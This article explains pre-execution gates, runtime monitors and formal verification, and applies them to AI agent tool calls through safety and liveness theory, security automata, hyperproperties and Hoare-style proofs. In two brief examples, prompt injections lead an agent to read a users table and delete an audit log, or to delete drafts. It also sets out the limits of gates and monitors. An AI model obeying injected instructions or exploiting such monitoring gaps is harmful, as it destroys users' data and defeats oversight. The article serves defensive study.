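# What pre-execution checks and formal verification can certify about software actions

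## What is checked when a program proposes an action

A pre-execution check is a test that software must pass before an operation it has requested takes effect. Operating systems have run such checks on ordinary programs for more than half a century. Developers now also apply them to AI agents, in which a language model chooses operations, such as sending an email or querying a database, and the surrounding software carries them out. Formal verification is a related practice that uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, or a set of rules, meets a precisely stated requirement. Both offer assurance about behaviour before it happens, but they work from different information and so give different guarantees.

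### Proposal and execution

A program deletes a file by sending a request to the operating system, which carries it out or refuses it. An AI agent works similarly. The model produces text that includes a structured request (a tool call) with a tool's name and arguments, and host software runs the tool. A gate is a component that receives the proposed action and allows or denies it before it takes effect.

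Many agents run without a gate that checks their actions before execution. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose user wants a summary of customer feedback. Someone has hidden an instruction in the feedback (a prompt injection), and the model responds with a database command that reads the table of users and then deletes the audit log. Without a gate, the host software may pass the command straight to the database, and monitoring software would record it only after the attempt. The AEGIS gate can also return "pending", which suspends the agent for up to five minutes while a person reviews the request. Its automatic decisions add a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a typical model response takes one to thirty seconds, so speed is a weak argument against gates.

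Separating the two steps also lets the check use facts that don't come from the model. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) treats every tool call as untrusted data and takes the facts for the decision from the company's own records. A model therefore cannot satisfy a rule about customer consent by writing that the customer has consented.

### A script that requests a deletion

Suppose a maintenance script runs every night on a company's server to free disk space. It lists the directories under `/data/tmp`, looks up their dates and requests the deletion of the old ones. The state is everything true of the world at a given instant that matters to the decision. In this example, it includes which directories exist, which files they hold and when each file last changed. An action is one operation that the script requests on the world outside it, such as deleting `/data/tmp/job17`.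 A trace is the sequence of actions or states in one night's run.

The gate decides by a policy, which is a set of written rules. Suppose the administrator writes: allow the deletion of a directory if it lies under `/data/tmp` and its own modification date is at least thirty days old. What the administrator cares about is slightly different, namely that no deletion outside that area ever happens and that no deletion destroys a recently changed file. Stated in a formal language, this concern becomes a specification, a precise statement of what a program or policy must satisfy. If $s_i$ is the state just before the $i$-th action $a_i$, every trace must obey

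$$\forall i:\; a_i = \mathrm{delete}(d) \;\Rightarrow\; d \in \mathrm{Tmp} \;\wedge\; \forall f \in d:\ \mathrm{age}(f, s_i) \geq 30 \text{ days}.$$

The policy looks like a fair rendering of this, and it isn't one. On Unix-like systems a directory's own date changes when a program adds, removes or renames an entry in it. The date stays put when a program overwrites the contents of a file that is already there. Four cases follow:

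| Directory under `/data/tmp` | Deletion satisfies the specification? | Gate's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in it has changed for a year | Yes | Allow | Correct approval |
| A user added a file yesterday | No | Deny | Caught violation |
| A user overwrote an existing file yesterday | No | Allow | Missed violation |
| Its files are a year old, but a program created and removed a temporary file there this morning | Yes | Deny | False alarm |

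Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, sorts the verdicts of program checkers into the same four groups. Soundness is the guarantee that whatever a checker approves really satisfies the specification, so a sound checker has no missed violations, and the administrator's gate is unsound. A false alarm is the rejection of something that would have satisfied the specification. Meyer calls a checker without false alarms complete. (Usage varies: in guidance on source-code analysis tools, SEI, the Software Engineering Institute, attaches "complete" to finding every violation and "sound" to raising no false alarms.)

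Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that denies every request is sound. It also depends on which requirement someone chooses. If the aim is to stop fraud, a bank that blocks a legitimate card purchase has raised a false alarm. Meyer points out that the same refusal makes the system unsound for a customer who expects the card to work as long as credit lasts. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, shows that for sufficiently interesting questions about programs, no checker can be both sound and complete (free of false alarms). Meyer would generally give up some completeness first, because a missed error does more damage than a false alarm, but adds that programmers soon abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms.

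Rice's theorem concerns what a program might do across all its possible runs, but a question about one deletion in one known state can be much easier to answer. The administrator could have the gate read the date of every file inside the directory, which would eliminate both errors in the table, provided nobody edits a file between the check and the deletion.

Gates that match patterns can't be repaired so simply. Yuan and colleagues tested theirs on 500 harmless tool calls, and it blocked six, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries with an "or" in their conditions, which resembled a known form of attack. The gate also blocked all 48 attacks in a suite that the researchers had assembled from known techniques. This does not establish soundness, and the researchers warn that new variants may get through. Even a 1.2% false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If one call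 in a thousand were an attack, a gate with this rate would block about twelve harmless calls for every harmful one.

### Before the run, before the action, after the run

Static verification checks the script's text before it runs. It aims to prove that every possible run satisfies the specification, including runs through branches that execute once a year. Suppose the script reads the name of its working directory from a configuration file, and one night that file is missing, so the name comes out empty and the script requests the deletion of the whole disk. An attempt to prove that the script satisfies the specification would fail at that branch, months before that night. Static verification cannot inspect the disk as it will be when the script runs, so the proof must either hold for every state the disk could be in or rest on a written assumption about it. The script's text must also be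 finished before it can be verified.

A check that runs just before each action can use the actual path, the current state of the disk and, if one is kept, a record of earlier actions. It doesn't need to predict what the configuration file might contain, because the request already includes the resulting path. However, it can't account for actions the script has not yet requested. If the script moves files into a directory and then asks to delete that directory, the check may approve the moves and refuse the deletion, leaving the job half done.

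After an action runs, an auditor can examine the whole trace, including effects that nobody foresaw. The auditor can establish, for example, that Tuesday's deletion broke Wednesday's payroll, and can use the finding to improve the rules, but this does not restore the deleted files.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) surveys 38 studies of AI agents and sorts them by when they check the agent's actions. Of these, 15 check a whole plan in advance, 8 check actions as they come up, 6 examine the record afterwards, and 9 have no defined time for the check. Most of the 15 require a finite workflow that someone has laid out beforehand. The survey uses "pre-execution" only for the check on the whole plan, and classes the check on each action just before it runs as "runtime".

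"Before execution" can mean before the run or before the action. A gate that judges actions one at a time works during the run, so it is a runtime monitor, a component that follows a run as it happens and reports, blocks or corrects violations. It is unusual only in that it decides before each action takes effect. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) makes the same distinction. It describes a class of mechanisms that observe the steps of a running program and terminate it when it is about to break a rule, and it puts firewalls and most operating-system protections in that class. Schneider saw no material difference if the mechanism instead replaces the offending step with an acceptable one. Compilers and theorem provers fall outside the class because they analyse a program's text to draw conclusions about all its possible executions, information that a monitor does not have.

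An approval from the gate means that the proposed action satisfies the policy, given the current state and history. A proof about the script means that every trace the script can produce, from every state the assumptions admit, satisfies the specification. Even a thousand nights of approved actions leave the script's branch for a missing configuration file unchecked if the file was always present. However, a proof covers only the version of the script that was verified and no longer applies once someone edits it, whereas the gate doesn't depend on the script's text. Because a monitor checks only the current run so far, it is far better suited to enforcing safety properties (nothing bad happens) than liveness properties (something good eventually happens) or hyperproperties, which compare several runs.

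### The reference monitor

A gate is a program, and careful designers can keep it short, which makes it much easier to prove correct than the software it controls. This idea goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The danger was a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs, because barriers around the machine don't stop someone who already has access.

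Anderson proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, data or a device against a list of authorized kinds of access. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the reference monitor.

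- It must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter the mechanism can switch off whatever protection it gives.
- The system must always invoke it. If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. In the second volume, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of proof.

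Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always in force. If the operating system itself was counted as the checking mechanism, the mechanism had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. On tampering, Anderson noted only that several attempts to break in had succeeded.

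Anderson did not consider testing by friendly attackers a substitute for analysis. Such testing can reveal flaws, but if it finds none, the system's security is still unknown. Anderson also listed the assumptions behind the reference monitor: the system has correctly identified its users, guards and locks protect the machine, communication lines are secure, and the hardware works.

### Agents that choose while running

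The maintenance script is complete before midnight, so it can be verified before it runs. An AI agent typically chooses each action after reading the result of the last one, and it may choose differently the next time it gets the same task. So there is often no finished program to verify, only a model, a set of tools and a request. Engineers can still prove properties of a fixed workflow around the model, but the gate has to do much of the checking.

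Google began offering such a gate to business customers as a preview product in November 2026. According to its documentation, Google Cloud evaluates each tool call that an agent proposes and denies any call that violates the customer's policies or departs from what the user wanted. The customer writes the policies in ordinary language, and a second language model judges the calls. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, recounts Google's example of a finance department's agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. Under the department's rule that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses, the agent can email them to the controller but not to an outside investor. If a planning document contains hidden text telling the agent to delete some drafts, the deletion is blocked because the user never requested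 it.

This gate does well on one of Anderson's requirements because it sits outside the agent, where the agent's model cannot simply rewrite it. Its coverage is incomplete, since the judge does not evaluate streamed responses. The judge is also a language model, and nobody knows how to prove a language model correct in the way Anderson had in mind. Google warns that verdicts may vary and advises customers to try the gate without enforcement first and to keep their other controls.

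Sankar and colleagues instead built their gate as an ordinary deterministic function. It takes a context $c_t = (a_t, o_t, H_t)$, consisting of the proposed call, evidence that trusted software extracts from the current state, and the history so far. For a policy $P$, it computes $D_P(c_t) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$. They gave a computer-checked proof that, for every policy and every context, the gate returns "allow" only if the context satisfies the policy's formal meaning. The proof does not make the agent itself any more predictable. The gate keeps forbidden actions from taking effect only if the evidence matches the real state of the world and every consequential call passes through the gate. People must also write their rules in a formal language, which is much harder than writing them in English for a rule like Google's, which applies "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's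 seniority".

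## Which properties can be enforced before a run, and which only during it

A gate can stop the finance department's agent from emailing unreleased results to an investor, but no gate can make the agent email them to the controller, because a gate can only allow or block requests and the agent may never make that one. The form of a requirement, such as whether it forbids an action or demands one, largely determines whether a check during the run can guarantee it, a proof before the run can, or neither can.

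### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma = s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$. If a program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of acceptable sequences, and a program has the property if every run it can produce is in the set. Let $S^*$ be the set of finite sequences of states, $S^\omega$ the set of infinite ones, and $\sigma_i$ the first $i$ states of $\sigma$.

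A safety property forbids something bad. The bad thing must happen at an identifiable point, and nothing that comes later may repair it. So $P$ is a safety property if and only if

$$\forall \sigma \in S^\omega:\; \sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\, \forall \beta \in S^\omega:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

Every run that violates a safety property has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. "The maintenance script never deletes anything outside `/data/tmp`" is a safety property because once the script has deleted a home directory, nothing it does later can make the run comply.

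A liveness property requires something good, and it must always remain possible for the good thing to happen:

$$\forall \alpha \in S^*\;\, \exists \beta \in S^\omega:\; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

"The script eventually sends its nightly report" is a liveness property, because no matter how many steps pass without a report, a later step could still send one. A liveness property can also require something to happen repeatedly. For example, freedom from starvation requires that a process keep making progress forever.

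Plenty of requirements are neither. Take "the script deletes only old directories until it has sent its report, and it does send the report". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, however mixed, is the intersection of one safety property and one liveness property. Let $\bar P$ be the smallest safety property that contains $P$. It consists of the runs whose every finite beginning could still grow into an acceptable run. Let $L$ contain all runs except those that lie in $\bar P$ but not in $P$. Then

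$$\bar P \cap L = P,$$

and it remains to show that $L$ is a liveness property. Suppose it weren't. Then some finite beginning $\alpha$ would have no continuation in $L$, so all its continuations would lie in $\bar P$ and outside $P$. We could then take them out of $\bar P$. What remained would still be a safety property, with $\alpha$ as one more forbidden beginning, and it would still contain $P$. But $\bar P$ was already the smallest such property, so there is no such $\alpha$.

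The distinction between safety and liveness matters because they need different proofs. To prove a safety property, one finds an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. To prove a liveness property, one typically finds a quantity that falls as the program works and cannot fall forever, such as the number of directories still to inspect. Monitoring during the run can generally replace only the safety proof.

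### What a monitor that can only halt enforces

Schneider's monitor watches one run and can intervene only by halting it. Let $\hat P$ be the test the monitor applies to a run, finite or infinite. Three observations limit what $\hat P$ can be.

1. The monitor has no information about what the program would have done on another occasion. It has to judge each run by itself, so a program satisfies the requirement exactly when all its runs pass $\hat P$.
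2. The monitor has no information about the future. Suppose a beginning $\tau$ fails the test while some longer run that starts with $\tau$ would pass. The monitor can't let $\tau$ through in the hope of that continuation, because the program may stop right there. A failed beginning must therefore stay failed: $\neg\hat P(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall\sigma:\neg\hat P(\tau\sigma)$.
3. The monitor has to act at some definite moment. If a run is unacceptable, it must reject that run after finitely many steps: $\neg\hat P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i: \neg\hat P(\sigma_i)$.

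Together, the second and third conditions imply that every unacceptable run has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable, which is the definition of a safety property. So monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

To specify what such a monitor does, Schneider used security automata. A security automaton has states and transitions, reads each step the program is about to take, and halts the program if the current state has no transition for that step. The automaton for "no send after reading a file" has two states, which we can call *clean* and *read*. In *clean*, a file read leads to *read* and every other step leaves the state as it is. In *read*, every step except a send leaves the state as it is, and a send has no transition. Suppose an assistant greets a client, opens a contract, summarises it and tries to mail the summary:

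| Requested step | State before | Transition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send greeting | *clean* | Stay in *clean* | The step runs |
| Read `contract.pdf` | *clean* | Go to *read* | The step runs |
| Compute summary | *read* | Stay in *read* | The step runs |
| Send summary | *read* | None | The monitor halts the program |

Another of Schneider's automata needs only one bit of memory, to record whether a seller has taken a customer's money. Once the seller has, the automaton permits no step other than delivering the service. This doesn't guarantee delivery, because the seller can still stop. The stronger requirement, that payment leads to service, is not a safety property.

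When several monitors of this kind run on the same program, together they enforce all of their requirements. A monitor for a stricter requirement also enforces every weaker one, but with false alarms.

The theorem works in one direction only, since monitors can't enforce some safety properties either. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody should wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation is detectable as soon as the limit passes, but a monitor can't enforce it because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. Halting does work if the limit counts the program's steps instead of seconds. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) describes another gap. If a program must perform a certain action before it stops, such as writing a log entry, a monitor that can only stop the program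 may itself cause a violation.

### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that a monitor can enforce properties beyond safety if it can do more than halt the program. Their edit automata can suppress an action while letting the program continue, and can insert actions the program did not request. The monitor must be sound, meaning that the actions visible to the outside world satisfy the property. It must also be transparent, meaning that it leaves already acceptable runs unchanged, which rules out a monitor that denies every action.

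The monitor gains this extra power by reporting to the program that an action has succeeded while withholding it. It keeps withholding actions until they form an acceptable sequence, then releases them all. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

Suppose a program that takes any action must eventually write an audit record. This is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce it. An edit automaton can enforce it by delaying the program's other actions until the program writes the record. For example, it can withhold the opening of an account and a change to its balance, then release all three actions together once the program writes the audit record. If the program never writes the record, none of its actions take effect, and a run with no actions satisfies the requirement.

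This technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An infinite run must be acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are:

$$\forall \sigma \in A^\omega:\; \sigma \in P \iff \{\sigma' \preceq \sigma : \sigma' \in P\} \text{ is infinite},$$

where $A$ is the set of actions and $\sigma' \preceq \sigma$ means that $\sigma'$ is a finite beginning of $\sigma$. The empty run must also be acceptable, and the monitor must be able to compute whether a given finite sequence is. (Edit automata can manage slightly more. If the actions so far leave only one acceptable continuation, and the monitor can compute it, the monitor can output that continuation itself.)

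All safety properties have the renewal form, as do some liveness properties and some that are neither. The property that a program eventually closes every resource it opens does not have this form. A program might open resources 1 and 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, close 3, and so on forever. It eventually closes every resource, but after the first step at least one is always open, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can safely release what it has withheld.

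Ligatti and colleagues note that pretence also has a practical limit. If a program sends an email and waits for the answer, the monitor can't withhold the email and still supply the answer. It also can't pretend to perform an action whose result must come from a system it doesn't control, or one whose effect would change with the delay.

AI agents run into this limit constantly, since their tool calls go to banks, mail servers and other companies' databases. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) analyses gates that decide on each tool call before an irreversible effect, and that can refuse a call without ending the run. If the gate has correct facts and must leave every compliant run untouched, it can enforce only safety properties, and only those it can track with the memory its rule language provides. It can't enforce Ray's example, "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation".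 An edit automaton could hold the payment until the agent requests the confirmation, but a gate has to decide at once. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it disrupts an agent that would have confirmed. Allowing the gate to replace the proposed call with a different one doesn't enlarge the class of properties it can enforce.

A spending cap, a rule to "send nothing after the user revokes access", and a ban on emailing personal data to strangers are all safety properties. But the gate can enforce the ban only as well as it can detect personal data, and to do this it typically relies on another model, which makes mistakes.

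Some agent designs still use the edit automaton. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) does so for agents that reach their tools through MCP, the Model Context Protocol. Its automaton returns at most one action for each action requested, so it can't hold back several actions and release them together. I doubt this limitation matters much in practice, because the rules the paper lists include rate limits and user consent before risky operations, which are safety properties anyway.

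### Actions that a monitor can only observe

Schneider's clock is one case of something general. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, divide actions into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe, and then compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, as long as the system keeps running.

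Both rules are safety properties. The monitor can prevent a login, but it can only observe failures and clock ticks. It can therefore enforce the first rule, because only a login can break it. Under the second rule, a run in which three ticks have followed a request is still acceptable, because a delivery could come next, so the monitor must not intervene. If a fourth tick comes first, the rule is broken, and the monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot prevent the tick.

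Basin and colleagues turned this into an exact condition. Let $U$ be the set of runs that can occur (here, runs in which time never stops), $\Sigma$ the set of all actions and $O$ the set of actions that the monitor can only observe. Every violation must already be beyond rescue at a point where the latest action is one that the monitor could have prevented:

$$\forall \sigma \in U:\; \sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i:\; \sigma_i \notin \Sigma^*O \;\wedge\; \forall \tau:\; \sigma_i\tau \notin P \cap U.$$

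Here $\Sigma^*O$ is the set of finite sequences that end in an action from $O$. A monitor exists if and only if the condition above holds, the empty run is acceptable, and an algorithm can tell which finite sequences begin some acceptable run. Schneider had shown only that safety is necessary.

If a rule is written as a finite-state automaton or in linear temporal logic (a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until"), an administrator can use an algorithm to check whether it is enforceable before anyone relies on it and, if it is, to construct the monitor. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows polynomially with the size of the rule, but the known algorithms can take exponential time. Adding time limits to the logic makes the problem EXPSPACE-complete, which is harder. For rules written as pushdown automata, which have an unlimited stack as memory, no algorithm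 can determine enforceability in every case.

In *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, Khoury and Hallé (2018) refine the division by separating a monitor's ability to stop an action from its ability to add one. A monitor can stop a program from opening a file, and it can also open one itself. It can stop an email but not write one on the program's behalf, and it can add a delay but not remove one. It can neither stop nor add a clock tick. These abilities depend as much on where the monitor sits as on the action. A monitor in front of a bank's payment interface can stop a transfer, while one that reads the account statement can only observe it.

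### Why a static checker rejects some safe programs

Rice's theorem limits what a static checker can decide. It applies to properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The argument rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose there were a perfect checker for "this program never deletes `/home`". For any program $M$ that deletes nothing, we could build a new program that runs $M$ and then deletes `/home`. The new program deletes `/home` exactly if $M$ stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every such $M$, which is impossible.

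A sound checker that always gives an answer must therefore reject infinitely many safe programs. If it rejected only finitely many, its developers could add them to a list of exceptions and have a perfect checker, which is impossible.

Hamlen and colleagues give a simple example of such a compromise. A checker for "the program eventually terminates" could accept only programs that terminate within 100 steps. It would never approve a program that runs forever, but it would also reject any program that terminates only after more than 100 steps.

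An algorithm can always answer that stricter question. In 100 steps a program can read at most 100 symbols of input, so the checker can try every possible input of that length. With a two-symbol alphabet there are $2^{100}$ such inputs, about $10^{30}$, so trying them all is impractical even though the question is decidable. Rice's theorem, however, rules out only a single algorithm for all programs. Someone can still prove that this particular maintenance script is safe, or write the script in a style that makes the proof easy.

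### Checking, monitoring and rewriting

Hamlen and colleagues compared static checking and monitoring with program rewriting, in which a tool alters a program before it runs so that it cannot violate a requirement. They classified the requirements each method can enforce using the arithmetic hierarchy, which ranks questions by how far they are beyond what algorithms can decide.

| Method | Requirements it can enforce | Example |
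|---|---|---|
| Static checking | Exactly the decidable ones (class $\Pi_0$) | The program terminates within 100 steps |
| Monitoring | At most the co-recursively enumerable ones (class $\Pi_1$) | The program never writes to the disk's boot sector |
| Rewriting | No class of the hierarchy matches | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

A requirement is co-recursively enumerable if an algorithm can detect, in finite time, any program that violates it, though the algorithm may run forever on a program that satisfies it. Monitored requirements have this property because an algorithm can check the finite beginnings of a program's runs one by one and stop when it finds a forbidden one.

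Deciding in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever write to the boot sector is as hard as the halting problem. A runtime monitor doesn't have to predict this, because it can wait until the program is about to write and block it then.

In this comparison, monitors can enforce everything that static checkers can, and more. Hamlen and colleagues let the monitor read the program's text, so it can run the static check itself as the program loads. They note that if the two methods get different information, each may enforce things that the other cannot. A gate that sees an agent's tool calls but not the program's text has different information from a static checker, so proofs may still enforce properties that it cannot.

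Class $\Pi_1$ also includes requirements that monitors can't enforce. Suppose a service lends programs a resource and can't take it back. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to the next one. The requirement is that no program uses the resource after its announcement. A monitor can detect a late use, so the requirement is in $\Pi_1$, but by then two programs may be using the resource at once. To prevent this, the monitor would have to hold back the announcement whenever the program might use the resource again, and predicting that is again as hard as the halting problem. Hamlen and colleagues therefore propose a narrower class for monitors, consisting of the requirements in $\Pi_1$ that rewriting can also enforce.

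A rewritten program must always satisfy the requirement, and if the original already did, the rewritten version must behave equivalently. For the secret file, the rewriting tool changes the directory-listing operation to omit the file. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and one that would have reacted to it no longer can. The tool does not need to determine which kind of program it is rewriting. A monitor would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file, and it could wait forever for the two to agree, because equivalent runs need not match step for step. Engineers can apply the same method to an agent by giving it a directory tool that omits the file.

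### Requirements that compare runs

Whether a program meets the secret file requirement depends on both what it does and what it would have done otherwise. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of such requirements. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, so it classifies whole systems as acceptable or not. Hyperproperties need not involve secrets. For example, "the mean response time over all runs is below one second" is a hyperproperty because whether a slow run is tolerable depends on how fast the others are.

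Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formulated, is the best-known example of a property that cannot be judged from the trace of a single run. It requires that commands from users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. Suppose two programs each hold a secret bit and print one bit. Program A always prints 0, and program B prints the secret. If the secret is 0, both produce the trace "secret 0, output 0", even though A satisfies noninterference and B violates it. A monitor that forbids this trace therefore stops A, which leaks nothing. Forbidding "secret 1, output 1" would likewise stop a program that always prints 1. But a monitor that permits both traces lets B leak the secret on every run.

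A gate can enforce a stricter safety property, such as "no send after reading a file". If the program sends no messages after it reads the file, no message can carry the file's contents. This rule also blocks harmless messages, such as an email about lunch, but tracking which data came from the file can reduce these false alarms.

A proof has all the runs to work with. One version of noninterference, called observational determinism, requires of a system with the set of runs $T$ that

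$$\forall t, t' \in T:\; t[0] =_L t'[0] \;\Rightarrow\; t \approx_L t'.$$

Two runs that start in states that look the same to a low user ($=_L$) must look the same to that user throughout ($\approx_L$). Finite beginnings of two runs are enough to show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement $k$-safety if $k$ finite beginnings always suffice, so this one is 2-safety. They proved that a $k$-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of $k$ copies of the system running side by side, so established methods for safety properties apply.

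With two copies the method is known as self-composition. Take a program with a secret variable $h$ and a public variable $l$:

`if h = 0 then l := l + 1 else l := 1 + l`

We append a copy of the program in which the variables are renamed $h'$ and $l'$. We must then prove that if $l = l'$ at the start, then $l = l'$ at the end, whatever $h$ and $h'$ are. This holds because both public variables grow by one in all four combinations of branches. If the second branch added 2 instead, the proof would fail for $h = 0$ and $h' = 1$, and those values would show the leak.

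The guarantee covers only what the definition treats as visible. This proof covers the values at the end of the run, so a program that loops forever when the secret is 1 can pass, even though a user who notices the lack of output learns the secret.

The method doesn't work at all for other versions of noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that chooses unpredictably between printing 0, printing 1 and printing the secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, as this version of noninterference requires. Without the first two choices, the system has fewer runs but violates the requirement, because it always prints the secret. Removing runs can't make a system violate an ordinary property that it satisfied before. Gates cut runs off, so a gate whose refusals depend on a secret can create a leak.

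Tools for such proofs exist. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, by Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, extends temporal logic with statements about several runs at once and presents a prototype checker for part of the new language. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, by Schneider, uses self-composition so that tools that already verify high-level designs of industrial systems can also verify hyperproperties. Some type systems also prove noninterference directly from a program's text.

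### Eight properties compared

In the table below, "yes" under static proof means people can prove the property for suitable programs, not that one algorithm can decide it for every program. The last column assumes that every relevant action passes through the gate and that the gate has correct information.

| Property | Kind | Static proof | Gate or other monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type safety: no operation receives data of the wrong kind | Safety | Yes. A sound type checker guarantees it but rejects some harmless programs. | Yes, if the monitor checks each operation inside the program, as the language Scheme does. A gate on external actions doesn't see these operations. |
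| The program terminates | Liveness | Yes, through a quantity that cannot fall forever. | No. No finite beginning violates it. Halting the program after a fixed time enforces a stricter rule and cuts off slow programs that would have finished. |
| The program finishes within 1,000 steps | Safety | Yes. An algorithm can even decide it for every program, though trying all inputs is impractical. | Yes, if the monitor counts steps and can halt the program, possibly with its work undone. |
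| No send after reading a file | Safety | Yes, if the text shows where the program reads and sends. | Yes, with one bit of memory. |
| Every request is answered | Liveness | Yes, on the assumption that the program keeps running and the services it needs respond. | No. A gate can't produce the missing answer. |
| Every request is answered within three seconds | Safety | Only with reliable assumptions about the speed of the hardware and other services. | No. The violating event is a clock tick, which no monitor can prevent. |
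| Output is independent of the secret | Hyperproperty | Yes, for example by self-composition. | Not exactly. A gate can enforce a stricter rule, such as no send after reading the secret. |
| Total spending stays below a cap | Safety | Yes for a workflow with bounded payments. If an agent chooses the amounts freely, the workflow must contain a check for the proof to rely on. | Yes. The gate keeps a running total and refuses any payment that would exceed the cap. |

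## Proving a whole program or workflow safe before it starts

Starting a program is an action that a gate can block. The gate checks the program only once, before its first step, so that check has to cover everything the program may do afterwards. The administrator can therefore let a program start only if there is a proof that every possible run of it satisfies the specification. The program then needs no further checks while it runs.

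### Preconditions and postconditions

Proofs of this kind often take the form of a Hoare triple, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare:

$$\{P\}\; c\; \{Q\}$$

If the precondition $P$ is true when the program $c$ starts, and $c$ finishes, then the postcondition $Q$ is true at the end. (A stronger version also requires that $c$ finish.) Take one line of a payment program, in which the assignment stands for making a payment and recording it:

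`if total + amount <= cap then total := total + amount`

To prove that spending stays within the cap, let both $P$ and $Q$ be $total \le cap$. The proof works backwards from $Q$. For $total$ to be at most $cap$ after the assignment, $total + amount$ must be at most $cap$ before it. The program reaches the assignment only if it has just tested exactly that. If the test fails, $total$ doesn't change, and $P$ already gives what we need. Put together, the two branches yield a formula called the verification condition:

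$$total \le cap \;\Rightarrow\; (total + amount \le cap \Rightarrow total + amount \le cap) \;\wedge\; (total + amount > cap \Rightarrow total \le cap)$$

This formula contains only arithmetic and is true for all numbers, which an SMT solver can confirm automatically. If a developer forgets the test, the condition becomes $total \le cap \Rightarrow total + amount \le cap$. That is false for a total of 90, an amount of 20 and a cap of 100, and the solver can return those numbers as an example of the bug.

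A program that works through a list of payments repeats the line an unknown number of times, so the proof needs an invariant, a condition that each pass through the loop preserves. Here $total \le cap$ works. In larger programs, finding the invariants is often the hardest part. The proof above also uses ordinary integer arithmetic. On a real machine, a sum too large for its register wraps around to a small or negative number, so a proof about machine code has to use the machine's arithmetic.

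### Code that arrives with its proof

Checking a finished proof is mechanical, even though finding one can take ingenuity. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) uses this difference to let an operating system's kernel run fast code from untrusted users. The kernel publishes a safety policy, which consists of a precondition, a procedure that computes the verification condition from machine code, and the axioms that a proof may use. The supplier delivers proof-carrying code, a program together with a proof of its verification condition, so the kernel only has to check the proof.

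In their example, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user's process. An entry has two words, a tag and a data word. The user's code receives the address of its own entry in register $r_0$. It may read both words, but it may write the data word only if the tag isn't zero. Apart from a clause about the size of $r_0$, the precondition is

$$\mathrm{rd}(r_0) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{rd}(r_0 \oplus 8) \;\wedge\; (\mathrm{sel}(r_m, r_0) \ne 0 \Rightarrow \mathrm{wr}(r_0 \oplus 8)).$$

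Here $\mathrm{rd}(a)$ means that it is safe to read at address $a$, $\mathrm{wr}(a)$ means that it is safe to write there, $\mathrm{sel}(r_m, a)$ is the content of memory at $a$, and $\oplus$ is addition that wraps around at $2^{64}$.

Suppose a user's program reads the tag and the data word, adds one to the data word and writes it back unless the tag is zero. Working backwards, we start with the write, which requires $\mathrm{wr}(r_0 \oplus 8)$. The branch before it weakens this to "if the tag isn't zero, then $\mathrm{wr}(r_0 \oplus 8)$", and the two reads add $\mathrm{rd}(r_0)$ and $\mathrm{rd}(r_0 \oplus 8)$. The resulting condition is the same as the precondition, so the proof is trivial. Without the branch, the condition would require write permission even when the tag is zero. The precondition doesn't grant that, so nobody could produce a proof and the kernel would reject the program.

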